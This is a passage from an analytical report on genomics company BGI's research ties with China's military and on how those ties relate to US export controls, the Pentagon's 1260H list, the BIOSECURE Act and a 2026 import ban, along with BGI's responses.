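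The study also traced ancestry. It distinguished Han Chinese from minorities including Tibetans and Uyghurs, and detected recent migration. Rasmus Nielsen, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on the study, said in Medical Xpress' *Analysis of largest set of genomes from pregnant women reveals genetic links* (2018) that the sample was large enough to reveal relocations caused by government policy. For example, many Han Chinese in the west were most closely related to people in the big east-coast cities. Other Chinese researchers later used the data to study how Uyghurs' genes affect their response to drugs. This is a normal medical question, but a delicate one because the United States has sanctioned two BGI subsidiaries over the treatment of Uyghurs.

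BGI re-analysed the prenatal tests on a military supercomputer because comparing so many genomes takes a great deal of processing power. Reuters does not report that PLA scientists chose the research questions or received the women's data, so the use of the supercomputer is weaker evidence of a military purpose than the grant in Chongqing.

Nielsen had planned to analyse a million women's tests with BGI next. He told Reuters that he instead ended the collaboration soon after the Cell paper, because new Chinese laws restricted foreigners' work with Chinese genomic data.

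### Who can see the data?

Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken privacy agreements or regulations. It did find that NIFTY's privacy policy allows the company to share data that is "directly relevant to national security or national defense security" in China. BGI denies ever having shared data for such purposes, and no public document shows that it has.

In the South China Morning Post's *BGI denies it shared genetic data of pregnant women with China’s military*, Peng Zhiyu, BGI's chief product officer, said that BGI supplies only the testing technology in its scientific collaborations, while its partners use data that they collect with consent. He added that BGI has no access to personal data in the process. Reuters stood by its report.

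Peng's account is a reasonable description of a hospital trial, but if partners keep the data they collect, PLA hospitals hold data on the women they tested. This does not contradict BGI's claim that it never gave the authorities data for security purposes. It is hard to reconcile with the broader claim in the Global Times that BGI has never provided prenatal data to Chinese authorities at all, unless a military hospital does not count as an authority.

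BGI's computer code shows that the company records a woman's country, height, weight and medical history, but not her name. BGI's claim about "personal data" is credible if the term means data that identify someone by name. It would be wrong if it meant that BGI cannot study the women's genes and traits, since the Cell paper reports such a study.

The evidence that BGI shared women's data with military researchers is weakest for women outside China. Fierce Biotech summarised Reuters as saying that BGI had shared data from millions of women around the world, but the joint studies that Reuters describes in detail used data from women in China. Reuters did report that the government-funded gene bank had stored data from foreign women, and that BGI had confirmed this. BGI later contradicted this in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Chinese company turns back women's health data claims*, saying that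 such data "are not stored in a gene bank in the Chinese mainland". No public evidence shows which account is correct.

The four women Reuters interviewed in Poland, Spain and Thailand had signed forms allowing BGI to store their genetic data and use it for research, but had not realised the data could end up in China. One, a Polish office administrator, had agreed to send her sample to Hong Kong, and said she would have chosen another test if she had known more. By September 2021, health regulators in five countries were examining NIFTY, according to Global Times' *BGI underscores data protection after report claims its products are ‘under scrutiny’*.

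BGI (2021) responded to the July report with a statement about its ethical standards and its record in medicine. The company used the often-quoted phrase "factually incorrect" to reject any suggestion that it had a motive other than better health. Reuters says BGI did not answer its questions about the military collaboration.

### Hearing loss

BGI and the PLA General Hospital also looked for genes linked to hearing loss. The hospital's interest is partly civilian, as shown by Lu's work on a prenatal test for deafness. Hearing loss is also a military concern because gunfire and explosions damage soldiers' hearing. Papers in Chinese military medical journals describe the hospital's research on stem cells and gene therapy for soldiers deafened in weapons training.

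Reuters included this among programmes "designed to enhance soldiers' performance", though "enhance" is a stretch here, as it is for the altitude drugs. According to the report, BGI also helped find the genes, and the hospital worked on therapy. Identifying a gene that causes inherited deafness may do little to help treat hearing damage from noise, so it is unclear how much the joint research helped soldiers.

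### Faster genome analysis on Tianhe-2

A sequencing machine reads a genome as a huge number of short fragments, and software must find where each one belongs by comparing it with a reference genome. A second program then looks for places where the person's DNA differs from the reference. These two steps took about 70 per cent of the total analysis time. Data from 2,000 people could fill 300 terabytes.

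The National University of Defense Technology helped speed up the matching of DNA fragments. Fragments can be matched independently, so a computer with many processors can handle a large number at once. Tianhe-2, for a time the world's fastest supercomputer, had 48,000 accelerator boards suited to such work. *Neo-hetergeneous Programming and Parallelized Optimization of a Human Genome Re-sequencing Analysis Software*, by Liao, Peng and five colleagues, all at the university, describes how they adapted the analysis to the machine.

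*SOAP3-dp*, by Luo, Wong and colleagues, describes another program, which matches DNA fragments on graphics processors. Its authors came from BGI, the military university and the University of Hong Kong, which ran a joint laboratory with BGI. The software has no obvious military function, and a cancer hospital or an army could use it for the same task.

Two of the researchers involved had military roles. Peng Shaoliang, who co-wrote both papers, was instrumental in developing the software that sped up BGI's sequencing analysis, according to Needham. He won military awards for his work and joined an expert group that advises the Central Military Commission on science and technology. Patent applications from 2020 also list him as a member of the PLA's Institute of Military Medicine. Liao Xiangke, a PLA major general, headed the university's supercomputer programme. He published seven papers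 that either had BGI co-authors or thanked BGI researchers for data and source code. Such acknowledgements show a looser connection than co-authorship, since sharing code is common in this field.

The US blacklisted the university over nuclear simulations on Tianhe-2, which are unrelated to genetics. BGI also used Tianhe-2, but sharing a computer does not connect the company to the nuclear work.

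BGI, which calls its use of Tianhe-2 commercial, told Needham that the machine had also solved problems with no military application. One of its examples was cryptology, which does have military uses. BGI said that Peng and Liao had been collaborators "for the purpose of academic exchange only", that the projects had ended and that it no longer had any affiliation with them. BGI wrote software with the university's staff, so it was a research partner even if it also paid for computer time. BGI in effect acknowledged this by calling the two men collaborators.

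## How do these ties justify US restrictions, and how does BGI respond?

The United States restricts BGI mainly through export controls, a Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies", a federal spending law called the BIOSECURE Act, and an import ban. None of the official reasons cites a particular study that BGI did with the PLA. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) comes closest, giving affiliation with the PLA as one ground for listing BGI Group. The BIOSECURE Act treats joint research with a foreign military as one sign that a company is a security risk, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment with Inclusion in FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). The export controls and import ban are based on concerns about genetic data and Xinjiang, according to FLCube's *BGI Group Subsidiaries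 Added to US Trade Blacklist by Commerce Department* and Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026).

| Measure | BGI companies affected | Official ground | Joint military research cited? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, 2020 and 2023 | Two subsidiaries, then three more | Treatment of Uyghurs (2020); risk of diversion to military programmes (2023, FLCube) | No | US exporters need a licence |
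| 1260H list, 2022 to 2026 | BGI Group, seven subsidiaries and MGI Tech | Affiliation with the PLA and the industry ministry; state assistance (U.S. Department of Defense) | PLA affiliation, but no study | The Pentagon cannot sign contracts with them |
| BIOSECURE Act, 2025 | None by name, but it covers biotechnology companies on the 1260H list | Risk to national security (Covington) | Yes, as one possible sign of risk | Federal money cannot buy their equipment or services, probably from 2028 |
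| Import ban, October 2026 | BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech | Forced labour and surveillance in Xinjiang (Newsroom America) | No | Customs blocks their goods unless importers prove that no forced labour was involved |

### Export controls

The Commerce Department can add foreign organisations to its Entity List if they pose a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy. It listed two BGI subsidiaries in 2020 over the treatment of Uyghurs, not ties to the PLA. In March 2023 it added BGI Research, BGI Tech Solutions (Hongkong) and Forensic Genomics International, saying that their "collection and analysis of genetic data" posed "a significant risk of diversion to China's military programs", as FLCube reports.

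The department's stated concern was genetic data rather than the joint research, and it did not say that any data had already reached the PLA. The joint research makes that risk easier to believe, since BGI has processed women's prenatal data on a military supercomputer.

### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The Pentagon added BGI Genomics in October 2022, according to BioCentury's *BGI Genomics placed on list of Chinese military companies* (2022). By January 2025 the list also included BGI Group, Forensic Genomics International and MGI Tech, according to Mondaq's *Congress Revisits the BIOSECURE Act*. In June 2026 the Pentagon added five more subsidiaries: BGI Americas, Complete Genomics, GBI Diagnostics, Innomics and STOmics Americas, according to WilmerHale's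 *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

The Pentagon lists Complete Genomics as a subsidiary of BGI Group, although MGI had already taken it over and agreed to sell it.

The Pentagon says it listed BGI Group partly because the company is affiliated with the PLA and with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian ministry. It also says that BGI "knowingly received assistance" from the government through research and industrial programmes connected with military planning. In MGI's case, the Pentagon identifies the assistance as a state designation called "Single Champion". It does not identify BGI Group's assistance, so readers cannot tell whether the Pentagon was referring to the altitude research. The Pentagon does not have to publish its evidence, as The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*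 points out.

The listing's practical effects have grown since 2022, when a BGI spokesperson told BioCentury that it did not trigger any specific action. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies or businesses they control. From June 2027, it will also be unable to buy goods or services that include theirs, with an exception for components. Another rule restricts Pentagon contracts with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed company, which could make it harder for BGI to hire lobbyists in Washington. Section 6703 of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) separately bars intelligence agencies from contracting with Chinese military companies in biotechnology.

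### What is a "military-civil fusion contributor"?

The Pentagon also calls BGI Group and MGI "military-civil fusion contributors to the Chinese defense industrial base". A company can meet the legal definition by doing much less than supplying the military, although the phrase suggests a supplier.

The original definition appears in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. It listed eight kinds of company, and belonging to any one of them was enough. They included companies that:

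- knowingly received state assistance through science and technology efforts begun by China's military-industrial planners
- were affiliated with the industry ministry, "including research partnerships and projects"
- were located in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone
- advertised on a military procurement platform.

The last category was any other company that the Secretary of Defense considered appropriate.

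Congress amended the law in December 2024, so the Pentagon can now list a company for being affiliated with the PLA or with certain government bodies, without also finding that it is a contributor. Some of the resulting entries have little to do with the military. For example, the Pentagon's only stated ground for listing CRRC, a train manufacturer, is that it is indirectly owned by the agency that manages the central government's companies. The list is no longer well described as aimed at the Chinese military "rather than the Chinese state broadly", which is how an analysis in Lawfare described the original law.

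Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars, sued over its own listing. It argued that the Pentagon's reading of the law gave officials "carte blanche to label essentially any commercial entity in China" a military company. The Pentagon had at first listed Hesai only for its affiliation with the industry ministry, and maintained that it did not also have to show that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry. During the lawsuit, it relisted Hesai on four grounds and added a finding that the company did contribute. The court ruled for the Pentagon in July 2025. Judges in such cases decide whether the agency's decision was reasonable and supported by evidence, not whether they would have made it themselves.

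The Pentagon's case against BGI Group looks stronger than its case against many other companies. BGI has shared a laboratory, patents and research papers with PLA institutions, which makes it affiliated with the PLA in an ordinary sense of the word. The label "contributor" adds little to the case, because a company can receive it without giving the military anything.

### The House committee's letter

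Lawmakers had pressed the Pentagon to list more BGI companies. On 29 March 2024 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to consider listing seven biotechnology companies, four of them connected with BGI (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). They cited a new provision which, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), requires the Pentagon to list Chinese companies that aid military biotechnology research.

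The letter called MGI and Complete Genomics subsidiaries of "PLA-affiliated firm BGI". As evidence against BGI, it cited the company's existing place on the Pentagon's list and a Washington Post article about China's collection of genetic data. It also cited an article by CSET's Anna Puglisi for the claim that MGI used Complete Genomics to compete in the American market while often obscuring its Chinese ties.

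The evidence on Innomics and STOmics concerned their links to BGI. Innomics had registered in Kentucky under the name BGI Americas Corporation and used the same trademark attorney as BGI. Its website did not mention BGI or MGI, but its sales material listed product codes for machines made by MGI and Complete Genomics. STOmics identified itself as a BGI subsidiary on its Chinese website but not on its English one.

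This is reasonable evidence that the companies belonged to the same corporate family and that some of them played down the connection, but not that any of the four did military research. The letter cited none of BGI's joint studies with the PLA, even though Reuters had reported on them three years earlier. It gave more direct evidence against Origincell, an unrelated company, which the committee's leaders said was the main supplier for a military-civil fusion project to store biological samples.

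The letter also misstated the law. It said a company qualified as a contributor if it received Communist Party assistance "through science and technology efforts". The actual definition required that the company receive the assistance "knowingly" and that the efforts come from the military-industrial planning apparatus. Without those conditions, a Chinese company with an ordinary state research grant might qualify.

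All four companies were on the Pentagon's list by June 2026. The timing is consistent with the letter having had some influence, but the Pentagon gave its own reasons and did not cite the letter.

### The BIOSECURE Act

An earlier version of the BIOSECURE Act, which Congress considered in 2024 but did not pass, named BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics and two companies from the WuXi group as "biotechnology companies of concern". President Trump signed a revised version on 18 December 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025). The revised version sets out criteria instead of naming companies.

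A company can be covered in two main ways. The shorter one is to be on the 1260H list and have any involvement in biotechnology equipment or services. The longer one is a new list from the White House's budget office. Covington explains that a company belongs on it only if it meets three conditions:

1. A foreign adversary's government controls or directs it, it is subject to that government's "administrative governance structure", or it operates on the government's behalf.
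2. It is involved in biotechnology equipment or services.
3. It poses a risk to US national security, for one of several specified reasons.

One of those reasons is doing joint research with the adversary's military, receiving its support, or being affiliated with it. The others are giving the adversary's government "multiomic" data, such as information about people's genes and proteins, and obtaining such data from people without their consent.

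BGI clearly meets the second condition. The documented research is also strong evidence that it meets the third, since BGI designed altitude studies with a PLA laboratory and wrote software with staff of a military university. BGI could object that the criterion refers to "engaging in" joint research, because it says its projects with the military university's two leading researchers have ended. The strength of that objection depends on how officials treat past research and whether other ties to the PLA continue.

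It is more doubtful that BGI meets the first condition. Joint research does not show that the state controls BGI, and the founders hold the controlling stake. But BGI runs the government-funded national gene bank, which could count as operating on the government's behalf. The phrase "administrative governance structure" is also vague enough that officials might apply it to BGI without showing that the state gives the company orders.

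The law already covers BGI Group, its seven named subsidiaries and MGI because they are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, so none of these questions has to be settled first. The joint research therefore matters mainly for the Pentagon's finding that BGI is affiliated with the PLA. If BGI were removed from the list, the budget office could still bring it under the law, but would have to show that all three conditions were met.

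The budget office must publish its list by 18 December 2026, and it does not appear to have done so as of early December. The government then has 180 days to issue guidance and another year to revise its contracting rules. The restrictions on 1260H companies start 60 days after that, which will be in August 2028 if officials use all the time allowed. Existing contracts can continue for up to five years after the rules change.

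The law does not ban BGI from the American market. A hospital or drug company with federal contracts can still use BGI's services for work outside those contracts, as long as it does not pay for them with federal grants or loans. The law also has exceptions, including one for medical products needed in a public health emergency.

### The import ban

On 28 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a ban under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act on goods from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, starting the next day. Customs officers now presume that the companies' goods involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise.

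According to Tang (2026), in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*, the department alleges that the companies either obtain materials from Xinjiang or work with the regional government to recruit, transport or receive forced labour. It also says that they supported genetic testing there, which it says helps the government monitor and repress ethnic minorities. These allegations do not involve the PLA or its research with BGI.

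Politicians have nevertheless connected the ban to national security. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the ban in the committee's release *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026) and called BGI a "state-controlled DNA collection company". The committee also repeated his June remark that BGI and WuXi AppTec "enable the PLA's biological experimentation". The phrase could literally describe the altitude study on monkeys, but it suggests something closer to weapons research, for which there is no public evidence in BGI's case. The release also says the Pentagon added BGI to its list in June, although BGI companies had been on it since 2022.

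### BGI's defence

BGI mainly responds that it is a private company. In its statement on the June 2026 listing, BGI Group said that claims of control by the Chinese government or military "are false". But the Pentagon had alleged affiliation and state assistance, not control, and BGI did not discuss its research with PLA institutions in the statement.

BGI also said that it shares its results through papers in leading journals. This fairly answers any suggestion that the known studies were secret, but it does not show that they had no military use. The PLA can also read published papers, and the head of a PLA laboratory helped to design the monkey study.

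BGI says that it does not serve patients in the United States and has no access to Americans' genetic data, Tang reports. If true, this answers one of lawmakers' main concerns, that BGI is collecting that data now. BGI could still be selling sequencing machines to American laboratories, though a laboratory can own a machine without giving the manufacturer its patients' data. BGI's statement also does not affect the evidence of its research with the PLA, because the documented joint research mostly used data from people in China.

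MGI told the Global Times that it would fight the import ban by challenging the designation and seeking removal from the list, according to Ma. It also called its American business a "limited part" of the whole, so the ban may do less damage than its wording suggests.

### The letters to Anna Puglisi

In 2024 BGI and MGI also responded through lawyers to Puglisi, whose CSET study of their ownership and state support was published that May. In her *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2024), she said that BGI's lawyers wrote to her on 17 June, accused her of defamation and asked her and CSET to retract the study and stop discussing its analysis. MGI's lawyers wrote in July and asked her to change what she had said. Both companies objected to her account of their ties to the government and to each other.

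BGI also disputed the study in public. By Puglisi's account, BGI wanted her to stop discussing the analysis altogether, which goes well beyond a company's right to ask for the correction of claims it thinks are false. She said Georgetown University had refused to cover her legal defence, so the threat could have been costly for her even if BGI never sued.

Puglisi also said that CSET's internal reviewers made criticisms "remarkably similar" to those of the companies' lawyers. She found this suspicious, but both groups may simply have noticed the same weaknesses in the study. Either way, the dispute was about ownership and industrial policy, so it has little bearing on the joint research with the PLA.

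### Other objections to the restrictions

China's government rejects the measures as a whole. In June 2026 its foreign ministry, quoted by WilmerHale, said the Pentagon's list showed Washington "overstretching the concept of national security". In October its commerce ministry called the import ban "political manipulation" and said it went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed. These are objections to American policy in general and do not address the evidence about BGI.

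The complaint that the Pentagon's list is too broad is stronger, and it does not come only from Beijing. The Next Web observes that the list's criteria are broad enough to include companies whose main business is consumer technology. Being on the list is therefore weaker evidence about any one company, including BGI, although there is independent evidence of BGI's ties to the PLA.

Puglisi supports a tougher policy, but argues that restricting companies one at a time leads to "whack-a-mole", because there will always be another one. She would rather the United States dealt with the Chinese system that supports them. She also doubts that export controls and tariffs can do much in biotechnology, where the advantage comes more from expertise and accumulated genetic data than from traded goods. The BIOSECURE Act partly addresses her first objection by using criteria instead of names, and by covering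 a listed company's parents, subsidiaries and successors if they also meet the budget office's criteria.
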